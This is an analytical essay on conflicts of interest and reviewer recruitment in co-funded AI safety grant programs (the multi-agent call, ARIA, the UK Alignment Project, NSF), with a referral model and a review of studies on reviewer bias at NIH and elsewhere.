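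They also ask about "philanthropic fit," meaning whether businesses are unlikely to solve the problem on their own because of some failure in markets, coordination or incentives. Google DeepMind's staff know better than most academics what AI companies are already working on. But they would also be judging what their own industry will neglect, and people at a company might prefer to think that it has a problem under control.

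The funders also wrote the research agenda, drawing on papers from three of the partners, and "research agenda fit" comes first among the things they consider. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners excluded work on the safety of single agents, purely conceptual or policy work, and simple game-theory models with no credible route to realistic AI agents. They also excluded projects on unequal access to agents and the concentration of power, which they said belong to a separate agenda.

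These exclusions mostly follow from the call's subject. The agenda calls for researchers to test and strengthen the existing infrastructure for agents rather than replace it, because established systems are hard to dislodge. Its example of an existing protocol is A2A, which Google introduced in 2025 to let agents communicate with each other. A researcher who thinks such protocols are the wrong foundation would struggle to fit the call. But the call also invites researchers to attack these protocols and criticizes them for tending to put usefulness before security, which reflects poorly on Google.

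There is a reasonable case for letting the funders judge proposals, because research on large groups of interacting agents is new and the organizations behind the call employ some of the people who know it best. An independent panel might include many of their collaborators anyway. But this call describes nothing comparable to NSF's procedure, which puts a public agency between the donors and the awards. If the funders share a blind spot, the published process includes no one else who could notice it.

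Three of the five partners also have some connection to Google. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* explains that Google.org is Google's charitable arm, and Google DeepMind is Google's research laboratory. Thore Graepel, a Google DeepMind scientist, has joined the Cooperative AI Foundation's board of trustees. Charity trustees don't usually score grant proposals, and there is no sign that Graepel scored any. But agreement among all five partners would be less impressive than agreement among five unconnected organizations.

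The call's criteria and FAQ contain no conflict-of-interest rule for reviewers, though NSF did have one. Businesses can be partners in a project but can't lead it, and the call states no exception for the funders' own employees. The multi-agent funders refused to read letters of support, which at least prevents applicants from using them to present a famous researcher's endorsement.

One or more of the funders can back a particular project and attach their own conditions. Schmidt Sciences caps overheads at 10 percent on any project it funds, which could deter institutions that charge much more. It also usually pays for longer projects through a series of one-year gifts, with later payments dependent on progress. Schmidt Sciences therefore judges those projects again after a year, without a new competition.

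According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the funders expected to notify applicants of their final decisions in autumn 2026. They had announced no awards by the start of November. The full $10 million would pay for only 10 projects at the maximum of $1 million each, or 33 at the lower tier's maximum of $300,000 each.

Google DeepMind said the call would support "a global network of independent researchers." Once the awards are out, outsiders can see what "independent" meant in practice by checking how many winners had earlier grants from the partners or had written papers with the partners' staff. A high number would not prove favoritism, since the partners have funded much of the earlier research in the area.

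### ARIA's own procedure

ARIA takes part in both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call, but its own programs work differently. Under its June 2024 rules, outside reviewers advise and a programme director recommends which projects to fund.

This gives one person a great deal of influence over a program, but it also makes that influence easier to see. ARIA publishes the names of its programme directors, so anyone can look up a director's former employers and coauthors, which outsiders can't do for the members of an anonymous panel. Publishing the director's name doesn't identify the reviewers who advise the director, though, and a director who chose like-minded reviewers would get less of a check from them.

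*Scaling Trust* is the ARIA program closest to the multi-agent call. Its budget is nearly £50 million, between six and seven times what the joint call offers. Researchers can apply at any time for money to build tools or do fundamental research that would help AI agents coordinate securely, and ARIA reviews the applications in quarterly batches.

Because ARIA reviews proposals in batches, it needs reviewers every few months, which could lead it to return to the same reliable ones. Each proposal also competes mainly with others that arrive in the same quarter. The director sees which earlier proposals were funded, so a later proposal might be rejected just because it resembles a project that ARIA already supports.

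It is unclear whether ARIA uses this procedure for its part of the multi-agent call. It could send proposals to its own reviewers and have a programme director make recommendations to the other funders, or its staff could just join the funders' discussion. The 2024 rules may also have changed.

### Who recruits, scores and decides

The table covers the four programs with private co-funders and, for comparison, ARIA's own programs. "Not stated" means the answer is unclear from the program's published rules and announcements discussed above.

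| Program | Who recruits reviewers | Who scores or advises | Who decides | Funders' part in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF program officers | Outside reviewers and program officers | NSF, after a program officer's recommendation | Philanthropies could observe |
| AI Safety Fund | Not stated; presumably the fund's manager | Planned advisory committee, but its role in scoring is not stated | Not stated | Company experts were to sit on the committee; the companies' association now manages the fund |
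| Alignment Project | The institute assigned Research Sponsors; who recruited the panel is not stated | Research Sponsors at the first stage, then a separate panel | Selection Board under the 2025 rules | Funders could score by their own criteria; whether they did is not stated |
| Multi-agent call | Not stated; Schmidt Sciences manages operations | The joint funders; any outside reviewers are not stated | The joint funders, with individual funders backing particular projects | Funders consider the applications themselves |
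| ARIA's own programs | Not stated | Outside reviewers advise | ARIA, after a programme director's recommendation | ARIA is the funder |

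## Where reviewers come from and how they are recruited

Among these funders, only NSF has published rules that make clear who recruits the reviewers. In fiscal year 2024, it collected 187,829 reviews of about 40,000 proposals, or nearly five per proposal. AI safety programs are much smaller, but they also recruit from a much smaller field, and the people who understand a proposal best often have some stake in the subject.

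### What the four groups know and want

Program officers know which proposals a funder has already turned down. *Find Reviewers*, NSF's guide to a search tool for its staff, covers declined proposals as well as awarded ones. Outsiders mostly see funded proposals, so an officer is most likely to notice that an idea failed review two years earlier under another title. Officers earn nothing from an award, but funding productive, well-known teams makes them look good, which gives them a reason to choose safely. They have to justify their recommendations to their superiors and stay out of cases where they have a conflict of interest.

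Some of the UK AI Security Institute staff behind the Alignment Project were also researchers in the field. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau described the institute's alignment team as both funding research and working on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. People who do this work can judge whether a method is likely to succeed, but they may also see proposals that fit their own research agenda as more relevant than someone else would.

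Academics know the methods and the literature. A complexity theorist can tell whether a proof technique is new, and a psychologist can tell whether an experiment has enough participants. Academics who review learn where their field is heading before the work is published. If a funder comes to see their subject as a priority, they will have more money to apply for later. They have to declare conflicts of interest and keep what they read confidential, but their universities rarely care how they score proposals.

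Company researchers know which experiments on frontier models are feasible, partly because they have access that others lack. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power. It also concedes that companies have no comparative advantage in many other kinds of research, and it wants outsiders to explore ideas that may not fit any one organization's plans. By that account, a company researcher would be an excellent judge of a proposal to test a new training method, but perhaps only an ordinary judge of a proposal in economic theory.

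Geoffrey Irving, who worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind before joining the UK institute, is more critical. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that safety work inside AI companies tends to cover a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink," and admitted having once underrated independent research for similar reasons. Irving was about to found an independent research organization, so had an interest in making this argument. Still, this former insider's account suggests how company reviewers might undervalue unfamiliar work even without favoring their employers.

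Companies whose researchers review proposals want to avoid embarrassing findings about their products, and they benefit when someone else pays for research they can use. These researchers also owe their employers confidentiality, which can make their reviews hard to interpret. A reviewer who knows that a similar experiment failed inside the company may give the proposal a low score and be unable to explain why.

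Staff at philanthropies know how earlier grants turned out. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruiting post from Coefficient Giving, lists private information about grantees among the advantages of working there. In the comments, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that this information was sometimes a reason for pessimism about organizations that another funder had supported. A professor reviewing a proposal from one of those organizations would probably not have that information.

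Foundation employees don't usually gain money from an award, but a public grant to one of their grantees seems to confirm their judgment and frees some of the foundation's budget. Coefficient Giving recruits founders to start organizations that it thinks the field needs, and an employee who had recruited a founder would find it hard to be neutral about the new organization's proposal. Foundation employees also answer to donors and may have promised grantees confidentiality.

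They are also short of time. According to the recruiting post, a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, nearly as much as the entire first round of the Alignment Project. A foundation in this position may find it easier to suggest reviewers to a program than to lend it staff for several weeks.

### Where the names come from

According to *Merit Review*, an older page on NSF's website, program officers find reviewers through their own knowledge of the research area, the references in a proposal, the programs of recent professional meetings, journal articles and applicants' suggestions. In slides about the review process, NSF also lists former reviewers as a source and advises prospective reviewers to introduce themselves to a program officer.

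Neither document shows how often officers use each source, but most of the sources favor people who publish in journals and go to academic conferences. Many AI safety researchers at nonprofits publish mainly on their own websites and on forums, so an officer would have to know of them already or hear about them from someone else.

A database can help officers find reviewers well beyond their personal contacts. In 2000, NSF had a central list of about 250,000 reviewers. That year it put 52,318 people, or about one in five, on panels or sent them proposals to review by mail. Officers still had to choose whom to ask from the list, and their own knowledge could influence the choice.

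With the search tool in *Find Reviewers*, an officer can search the full text of proposals submitted since November 2006 by keyword. The results list each proposal's reviewers, its applicants and the reviewers the applicants suggested. The officer can find people they have never met this way, but only those with some earlier connection to NSF. The results also depend on choosing the right keyword. "Alignment" is an old genetics term for matching up DNA sequences, so a search for it would probably return many biologists.

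The tool can also bring up reviewers whom applicants suggested years earlier. NSF's *Chapter III* explains that officers may ignore these suggestions, but they stay in the records, where a different officer searching for the same topic can find them. An applicant who suggests a close colleague may therefore help that colleague become a reviewer in a program the applicant has never heard of.

Past grantees are an obvious choice because the funder has already judged them competent and knows how to reach them. They may also feel they owe the funder a favor, which makes them more likely to agree to review. In a jointly funded program, all of a co-funding foundation's past grantees have a tie to one of the program's funders, whereas a government's past grantees have no special link to the private co-funders.

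The same is true of lists that co-funders supply. None of the programs has published such a list or confirmed using one. The UK AI Security Institute offered Alignment Project winners support from experts in "our network," but it didn't say whether the panel came from that network. A program could use a co-funder's list to find competent people quickly in a new field, but if the list consisted mostly of the co-funder's grantees and advisers, the panel would be filled with people who have ties to the funder. The program could limit this by asking several co-funders for names and recording where each name came from.

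Officers also ask the people they have already recruited to suggest others. NSF's 2000 report lists mail reviewers, panelists and visiting scientists among those who helped identify new reviewers. NSF (2024) also encouraged readers of its open call for volunteers to share it with colleagues who might be interested, so some respondents will have heard about it from existing reviewers.

### How referrals change a pool

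A simple model shows how referrals could affect a pool over several rounds. Suppose that every reviewer recommends one person and that the people they recommend make up the next pool. Let *s* be the share of current reviewers with a funder tie. A reviewer with a tie recommends someone else with a tie with probability *a*, and a reviewer without one does so with probability *b*. The share in the next round is then:

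*s′* = *as* + *b*(1 − *s*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*s*

If *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.15, and 20 of the first 100 reviewers have ties, those 20 recommend 16 people with ties and the other 80 recommend 12, so the next pool has 28 with ties. The two pools after that have about 33 and 37.

The growth slows down and eventually stops. Setting *s′* equal to *s* gives the share at which the pool settles:

*s* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*) = 0.15 / 0.35 ≈ 43%

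At this point, about 43 reviewers have ties and 57 do not. Each round, the 43 recommend between eight and nine people without ties, and the 57 recommend the same number with ties, so the share stays the same. The starting share doesn't affect where the pool ends up. If 70 percent of the first pool had ties, the share would fall to about 60 percent, then 54, and keep falling toward 43.

If 43 percent of the qualified field has ties, as in this pool, then the pool is representative, even though each group of reviewers mostly recommends its own members. For example, if half the field had ties and both groups recommended their own members 80 percent of the time, the share of reviewers with ties would settle at exactly half. Recommending members of one's own group distorts the pool only when one group does it more strongly than its size would explain.

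The result is sensitive to *a*. If reviewers with ties recommended others with ties only half the time, the pool would settle at 23 percent. Both probabilities in the example are invented. To estimate them, a program would have to record who recommended whom.

The model also leaves out all recruitment other than referrals. If half of each new pool came from referrals and half from a random draw from a field in which 20 percent have ties, the share with ties would settle at about 26 percent instead of 43. A program could therefore avoid most of the effect and still use referrals.

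The model also does not account for the limited number of researchers in a small field. If only 30 qualified researchers had ties to a program's funders, a pool of 100 could not include 43 of them. But ties can also form after recruitment. A researcher may join the pool with no link to any co-funder, make a good impression on a panel, and win a foundation grant the next year. The share of reviewers with ties would then rise even without any recommendations.

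Finally, the model counts only reviewers' ties, so it can explain how a panel comes to include many of a funder's grantees but not whether those reviewers would score proposals differently.

### How conflict rules can distort a small pool

Rules against conflicts of interest can also change the mix of reviewers. For example, a program might have a pool of 70 academics, 20 company researchers and 10 philanthropic staff, and bar anyone who applies in a round from reviewing in it. If 50 of the academics, five of the company researchers and two of the philanthropic staff apply, the pool shrinks from 100 people to 43, and the share of academics falls from 70% to about 47%.

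| Group | In the pool | Apply | Still eligible | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 70 | 50 | 20 | 70% | 47% |
| Company researchers | 20 | 5 | 15 | 20% | 35% |
| Philanthropic staff | 10 | 2 | 8 | 10% | 19% |

When applicants are barred from reviewing, academics lose their majority among reviewers and the share of philanthropic staff almost doubles, although nobody intended this. Academics apply more because grants pay for much of their research, whereas company researchers usually have a budget already. If a program bars its co-funders' employees from applying, as NSF did with its philanthropic partners, the rule never excludes them as reviewers. A program that strictly enforced the rule could therefore end up with fewer conflicts of interest but more reviewers with ties to its funders.

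The 20 academics who remain may not be typical either. Some will have skipped the round because they already have enough money, perhaps from one of the co-funders. Others will work on topics the call excludes, and they may know less about the subject matter of the proposals than the applicants do.

A conflict-of-interest rule can exclude many potential reviewers or very few, depending on its scope. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the Alignment Project received about 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If the institute had barred everyone employed at those institutions from reviewing any proposal in the round, it would probably have lost much of the academic field, whereas barring reviewers only from their own institutions' proposals would have excluded hardly anyone. Nothing suggests that the institute used the broader rule.

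A program can't be sure which reviewers are ineligible until the deadline has passed, and by then it may have only a few weeks to finish the reviews. An officer who loses half a panel at that point will probably call the people who are easiest to reach, including a co-funder's staff. A two-stage competition helps by identifying applicants earlier. The Alignment Project knew who its applicants were five weeks before full proposals were due, so it had time to find replacements.

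### How philanthropic funds have handled close ties

Philanthropic AI safety funds have long faced severe conflicts of interest because their grantmakers often know the applicants personally. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk among other things, once published a draft conflict policy for comment under the title *Request for Feedback*. The fund expected to make many of its grants to people its members already knew, so the draft relied mainly on disclosure and required members to step aside only in a few cases.

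Under the draft, a member would have had to step aside if the applicant was close family or a current or recent romantic partner. A housemate could still vote, as long as the fund made the connection public if it awarded the grant. Close friends could vote after disclosing the friendship, as could members who had worked with the applicant on a significant project, meaning one with at least $10,000 at stake or more than 50 hours of work. Members didn't need to disclose ordinary friendships.

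The person who drafted the policy defended it on practical grounds. The members worked part-time and could spend no more than about an hour together on each grant. Usually only one or two of them knew enough about a project to judge it, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. If they stepped aside, the others would either reject a good proposal or rely on the judgment of those who had stepped aside, which would make the vote a weak independent check.

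Critics in the comments thought this was far too lax. One argued that close friends and active collaborators should always step aside. This commenter said they could still pass on what they knew, and other members would then have to look at the grant more carefully. Another objected that the policy would have achieved nothing if members with serious conflicts ended up making the decision anyway.

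EA Funds, which includes the Long-Term Future Fund, took nearly the opposite approach in an internal policy that it described as a beta version. Members who were close friends with an applicant, worked closely with them or lived with them would normally neither discuss the grant nor vote on it. They would also give up access to the evaluation document so that their colleagues could speak freely, though they could still provide information as a reference would. The policy did not require the fund to disclose any of this publicly.

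The beta policy was better at keeping friends out of decisions, while the draft would have let donors see when a friend had taken part. A fund could do both. The main argument against disclosure is privacy, since some of these relationships are romantic.

Even the stricter policy had an exception for small fields. In one of its examples, the only person who understands an area of technical AI safety lives with the applicant, and no suitable grantmaker elsewhere has time to help. EA Funds would discuss the conflict carefully, perhaps involve its trustees, and then possibly make the grant. ARIA's rule that a colleague takes over from a conflicted programme director has no such exception. A public agency with several directors can follow such a rule more easily than a few part-time volunteers can.

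Co-funded government programs fall in between. They have staff to enforce the rules, but on a narrow technical topic they may face the same choice as the fund in the example. They could at least record each exception, so that auditors can later see how often the only available expert was also a friend.

### From the UK institute to Resolution

People also move between the four groups. In June 2026, three members of the UK institute's alignment team helped found a nonprofit called Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. They were Geoffrey Irving, by then the institute's chief scientist, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts. The other founders came from Timaeus, a research nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured post in mathematics to work at Timaeus.

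The following month, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. The philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet," according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its contribution, the commitment is more than four times the total for the Alignment Project's first round. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base grant of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. It also reports that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

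The founders had been close to the Alignment Project. Resolution wrote in its launch post that the institute's alignment team "ran" the project, and *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile from the research training program MATS, credits Holness-Tofts with leading its strategy and operations. They may also have chosen the winners, but these descriptions don't establish that.

None of these accounts describes Irving, Pfau or Holness-Tofts reviewing proposals. A person can run a competition by setting deadlines, recruiting reviewers and dealing with funders, without scoring any proposals. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* mentions advising most of the institute's research teams but not judging grants. But UK AISI offers grant recipients its alignment team's help in shaping their projects, which is very close to what Research Sponsors did, so some members of the team were probably sponsors and screened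 first-stage applications. Whether any of the three was among them is unknown.

The grant from Coefficient Giving doesn't create a funder tie in that round even if they were. UK AISI doesn't name Coefficient Giving among the project's backers. The institute had also announced the awards in February 2026, months before Resolution announced its grant, so the six weeks of talks would have begun after the awards were announced unless the grant was confirmed long before its own announcement. The Timaeus founders had an earlier connection but didn't work at the institute. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants totaling $1,557,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for the organization.

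Buck Shlegeris, an adviser to the Alignment Project, is in a similar position. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving funds his organization, Redwood Research. This places him in Coefficient Giving's philanthropic network but doesn't tie him to a funder of the Alignment Project, since Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to fund it.

The case matters more for later rounds and other programs. Irving planned to keep advising the UK institute after leaving. If Resolution ever applied to one of the institute's programs, Irving would have a conflict of interest in any decision about the application. If Coefficient Giving co-funded such a program, all of Resolution's founders would have a tie to a funder.

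Resolution can also become a funder, because its base grant includes a small budget for regranting, part of which it plans to spend on alignment research elsewhere. Staff who ran the Alignment Project may have seen hundreds of rejected proposals, some of which would be good candidates for this money. A second chance would help the applicants, but they submitted their ideas to a government body in confidence, which the former staff presumably still have to respect. Resolution could avoid the problem by inviting new applications.

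Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, and the same skills qualify them to do research, manage a public program and advise a foundation, so it would be unfair to treat these moves as evidence that anyone favored a future funder. Descriptions of reviewers can also go out of date quickly. Irving has worked for three AI companies or laboratories, a government and a nonprofit with a foundation's money to give away, but a count of current employers would put Irving in just one of the four groups.

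### Other ways to recruit

A program that relies less on personal contacts may get reviewers who know less about the applicants. How much this matters depends on the kind of grantmaking. In the comments on the Coefficient Giving post, an occasional temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund said the fund brings in people from the AI safety community for a month or two to direct millions of dollars. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that choosing among applications takes far less time and context than finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. Jointly funded programs mostly choose among applications, so by this reasoning they can manage with reviewers who aren't insiders.

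The smallest change to recruitment is an open call for reviewers. NSF's 2024 call asked volunteers for a two-page CV and welcomed people from universities, industry and government. It did not mention nonprofits, where many AI safety researchers work. An open call reaches people program officers don't know, but those who respond may be unusually interested in the subject or have more free time than most. An officer also still chooses among them. NSF asks the reviewers it selects to provide demographic information voluntarily. An AI safety program could use the same form to ask whether reviewers have received grants from its co-funders or worked for them.

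A random draw keeps the officer from choosing the reviewers. The program makes a roster of everyone competent to review, then picks names by lot and replaces anyone with a conflict. If 20 percent of the roster have funder ties, a panel of 10 will have two such members on average and about a 3 percent chance of having five or more. But a lottery doesn't correct a roster that already has too many people with ties. If the program built its roster through referrals and 43 percent of the people on it have ties, the chance of five or more rises to about 44 percent.

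A pure lottery could also assign three psychologists to review a proposal for a proof about neural networks. Drawing reviewers separately within each specialty would prevent this, at least where a specialty has more than a few members. In the smallest specialties, drawing from four people differs little from asking all of them.

Applicants can also review one another. This would solve the shortage in the conflict example, because the 57 people who applied would become the reviewers. In the first stage of the Alignment Project, if each of the 800 applicants had read three rival applications, every application would have had three readers and no sponsor would have had to judge 40. Neither officers nor co-funders would choose the reviewers directly, though whoever wrote the call would still influence who applied.

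Applicants who review each other's proposals may mark down their rivals. NSF tried a version of this system in a sensors program in 2013, with each applicant reviewing seven other proposals. To discourage marking down, it moved an applicant's own proposal up slightly if their rankings agreed with those of the other reviewers. The trial was meant to make review workable, so it can't show what would happen to ties to funders. The bonus also has a drawback in a field that wants new ideas, because a reviewer who sees promise in an unusual proposal does better by ranking it as they expect others will.

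Another safeguard is to divide the applicants into two groups, each with its own budget, and have each group judge the other. Nobody then gains by giving a low score. But if one group is much stronger, some of its good proposals will go unfunded while weaker ones in the other group are funded. Applicants would also have to show their unpublished ideas to rivals, which some might refuse to do, especially company researchers. And a program that wants newcomers to the field would have them judging specialists, which could bring fresh perspectives or lead to very bad decisions.

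Software can match reviewers to proposals by comparing the text of a proposal with each reviewer's publications. Large computer science conferences already assign papers this way because they have too many for a few organizers to handle. The matching doesn't depend on personal connections, but the closest matches will often be the applicant's coauthors, so the grant program has to remove conflicts of interest afterwards. The software will also miss people whose best work isn't in the database, which for AI safety needs to include forum posts and technical reports as well as journal articles.

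Matching reviewers closely to a proposal's topic may not do much to reduce their ties to funders. If one foundation has paid for most of the research on a narrow topic, the matching software will find that foundation's grantees because they wrote most of the papers. A program could ask for the 30 best matches instead of the best three, then draw names at random from those without conflicts. The reviewers might be slightly less expert, but the program would have more of them to choose from.

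Funders could compare these methods fairly cheaply. In a single round, a program could have its officers recruit one panel as usual, recruit another by lottery or software, and send both the same 50 proposals. It could then count the members of each panel with funder ties and measure how far the panels' rankings differed. A third group of specialists, not told which panel wrote each review, should also check the reviews for technical mistakes, because a panel with fewer ties is no improvement if its members can't understand the proposals.

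## What studies of grant panels show about reviewers' ties to applicants

How a program recruits its reviewers affects the awards only if reviewers with ties to applicants judge proposals differently from those without. No published study appears to have tested this in a jointly funded AI safety program, so the evidence comes from other fields, mostly medical research.

Studies of grant panels offer little evidence about reviewers' ties to applicants. *Gender and Discipline Shape Length, Content and Tone of Grant Peer Review* (2025) describes evidence on grant review as scarce compared with research on journal review. It compares reviewers' reports by discipline and gender, but not by reviewers' ties. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on AI in federal grantmaking, calls for more research on how to staff reviews of AI proposals. (A NOFO is a notice of funding opportunity, the US government's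 term for a call for proposals.) It also notes that people still disagree about how far agencies manage reviewers' biases and conflicts of interest.

### Three kinds of closeness

A reviewer and an applicant are intellectually close if they work on similar problems or build on each other's ideas. They are personally or institutionally close if they are friends, coauthors or colleagues, or if one trained the other. They can also be close because the same foundation or company funds them both.

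Conflict-of-interest rules mostly cover personal and institutional ties between reviewers and applicants. Researchers who study grant panels have more often measured intellectual closeness, because they can infer it from publications. Few rules and even fewer studies cover shared funders.

People who share a funder often also work on the same problem and write papers together. A foundation might support two people because they work on the same problem, then invite both to a workshop where they decide to write a paper together. If one later favored the other's proposal, an outsider would struggle to tell which connection was responsible.

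### Expertise and bias at the National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, uses committees of scientists to score most of its grant proposals. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, linked 93,558 applications to the committees that scored them and to the names of everyone who attended their meetings. The average meeting had 30 reviewers, 17 of them permanent members serving four-year terms and 13 temporary.

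Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the five years before the meeting. NIH barred reviewers from judging applications by their coauthors, advisers, former students and colleagues, but let them judge applications by scientists they had cited. The average applicant had two close reviewers on the committee, one permanent and one temporary.

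In Li's model, a close reviewer judges the quality of a proposal more accurately than other reviewers do, but also gets a personal benefit, *B*, if the committee funds it. The committee wants to fund any proposal with an expected quality above a threshold, *U*. An impartial reviewer recommends proposals above *U*, while a close reviewer recommends those above *U* − *B*. If *U* is 70 points and *B* is 5, the close reviewer recommends everything above 65. The committee can still gain from this advice even if it knows about the bias, because the close reviewer is better at telling a 60 from an 80. But if *B* is large enough, the close reviewer will recommend almost any proposal in the area, and the committee does better to ignore the advice.

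Bias and expertise should have different effects on who gets funded. Bias helps every close applicant, whereas expertise helps the good ones and hurts the weak ones. In simplified form, Li estimated this equation:

*F* = *bC* + *eDQ* + *qQ* + other factors

*F* is the chance of funding, *C* is the number of close permanent members, and *Q* is the quality of the proposal. *D* equals 1 if at least one permanent member is close and 0 otherwise. The coefficient *b* measures bias, since it raises the chance of funding by the same amount for good and bad proposals. *e* measures expertise, meaning how much more strongly the committee responds to quality when a permanent member knows the area.

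To estimate the equation, Li needed to know the quality of rejected proposals as well as funded ones. Applicants for these grants had often nearly finished the research they were proposing, so they tended to publish it even if NIH turned them down. Li matched each application's title to papers the applicant published around the time of the review, too early for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those papers later received.

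Reviewers also tend to cite good scientists, so a simple comparison would not separate quality from favoritism. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of close reviewers but different numbers of close permanent members. Permanent members have more influence because they write most of the first assessments and must attend every discussion. Otherwise they resemble the temporary members, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

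Having a permanent committee member close to the applicant, instead of a temporary one, raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 percent. About 0.5 points of this increase came from bias. To gain as much on merit, an applicant would have needed a proposal about a quarter of a standard deviation better. But committees also responded over 50 percent more strongly to a proposal's quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant. Among proposals for new projects, having one more member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 1.9 points for the strongest quarter and seems to have lowered it by 0.8 points for the weakest.

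Li then simulated what would have happened if the committees had treated close applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced two to three percent fewer papers and citations. The benefits of expertise therefore slightly outweighed the harm from bias. The journal version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), cautiously states that the benefits only "weakly dominate" the harm.

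NIH did not assign reviewers at random. Its staff matched proposals to reviewers by topic, and called in temporary reviewers when the permanent ones were too busy or didn't know the subject. A permanent member might therefore be more likely to know a famous applicant's work, while an obscure applicant would need a temporary reviewer. Li checked for this and found that applicants with one close permanent member looked almost identical to those with one close temporary member. Li also compared the same applicant's results at different meetings and got a similar estimate, 0.71 points of bias for each additional close reviewer. This comparison can't fully rule out that a scientist's proposals get better at the same time as more reviewers start citing their work.

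### An experiment in which close reviewers were harsher

Random assignment avoids these problems, and the best-known experiment to use it found the opposite. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, worked with a US medical school offering prizes for research ideas on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The school received 150 proposals of about six pages each and had 142 of its own researchers score 15 apiece, for a total of 2,130 scores. The evaluators worked alone and didn't know who had written the proposals.

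To measure how close each proposal was to an evaluator's work, Boudreau and colleagues hired a librarian to tag the proposals with the standard keywords that the National Library of Medicine uses to index papers. They compared these tags with the keywords on the evaluator's publications. They treated each set of keywords as a vector and measured distance by the angle between the two vectors. An angle of zero means that the keywords occur in the same proportions, and a right angle means that the two sets have no keywords in common.

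Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Those whose work was most distant from a proposal scored it about 0.9 to 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale than those whose work was closest, depending on the statistical controls. Evaluators who had never published on endocrine disease also gave scores about 0.4 points higher than those who had. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so the experts can't simply have received worse ones.

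The most likely reason is that experts notice more flaws. Boudreau and colleagues also considered whether evaluators were marking down their rivals. Scores fell steadily as closeness increased, and did so for almost all the evaluators, whereas one would expect rivalry to cause a sharp drop for the very closest proposals. The effect also didn't differ significantly with an evaluator's seniority or gender, but those tests used only 689 of the scores and were too imprecise to rule out a fairly large difference.

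Stephen Gallo of the American Institute of Biological Sciences and coauthors similarly found that the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best, Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd*.

The medical school's evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of proposals, although a little novelty helped. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in a proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. They could not randomly assign novelty, so the most novel proposals may have been worse on average.

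### Why closeness helped at NIH and hurt at the medical school

Part of the answer may be that the two studies measured different things. A scientist who cites a paper has usually found it useful. Sharing keywords only means that two people work on the same subject, and they may think each other's methods are hopeless. In AI safety, two researchers who both study how to supervise powerful AI systems would look close by keywords even if one had spent years arguing that the other's approach can't work.

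The procedures also differed. NIH reviewers knew whose proposals they were reading, discussed them in a meeting, and were dividing up money that could help their own specialties. The medical school's evaluators read anonymous proposals alone, and about two-thirds of the scores came from people outside the disease area, who had little to gain from the result. Boudreau and colleagues thought NIH's meetings and named applicants made it hard to attribute Li's result only to intellectual distance.

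Both results could be true of the same reviewer. A reviewer might find more faults than anyone else in a proposal on a familiar subject when scoring it alone, then argue in the panel meeting that the subject deserves the money. If so, harshness would be more common in programs that collect only written scores, and favoritism in programs whose panels meet.

### Personal ties and similarity

The best-known grant figure on the kinds of ties that conflict rules usually cover comes from a study of Swedish medical grants. It reported that applicants with an affiliation to a reviewer received scores about 15 percent higher, and that women received scores about 10 percent higher than men. Sandström and Hällsten amended their study 12 years later in *Correction to: Persistent nepotism in peer-review* (2020). They explained that they had misinterpreted how some effects in their model combined, and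 so had overestimated gender inequality. They did not withdraw the result about reviewers, but their original comparison involved both gender and affiliation, so the 15 percent figure needs rechecking before anyone relies on it.

The Swedish Research Council had raised a different objection in Läkartidningen, a Swedish medical journal. It argued that applicants with declared conflicts could score higher without any nepotism, and that only further research could establish the cause. This is a fair point, since productive scientists have more collaborators and are more likely to know someone on the committee. The council also rejected the pair's proposal to put non-researchers in charge of the process.

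Journals are a useful comparison because their reviewers judge finished work. PLOS ONE asks reviewers to consider only whether a paper is scientifically valid, which should leave less room for taste than reviewing a grant proposal does. Yet across 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts, reviewers favored authors who were closer to them in the network of coauthors. Each step closer was associated with a score about 0.11 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of this correlation may reflect real differences in the papers.

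Applicants choose the reviewers they suggest partly for being sympathetic, and will probably leave out critics of their approach. The medical school experiment assigned evaluators to proposals at random, so the close ones could include such critics. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect suggested reviewers to be harsh, even though they are usually experts. An agency can learn more by comparing the scores that suggested and other reviewers give to the same proposal, which removes differences in quality between proposals.

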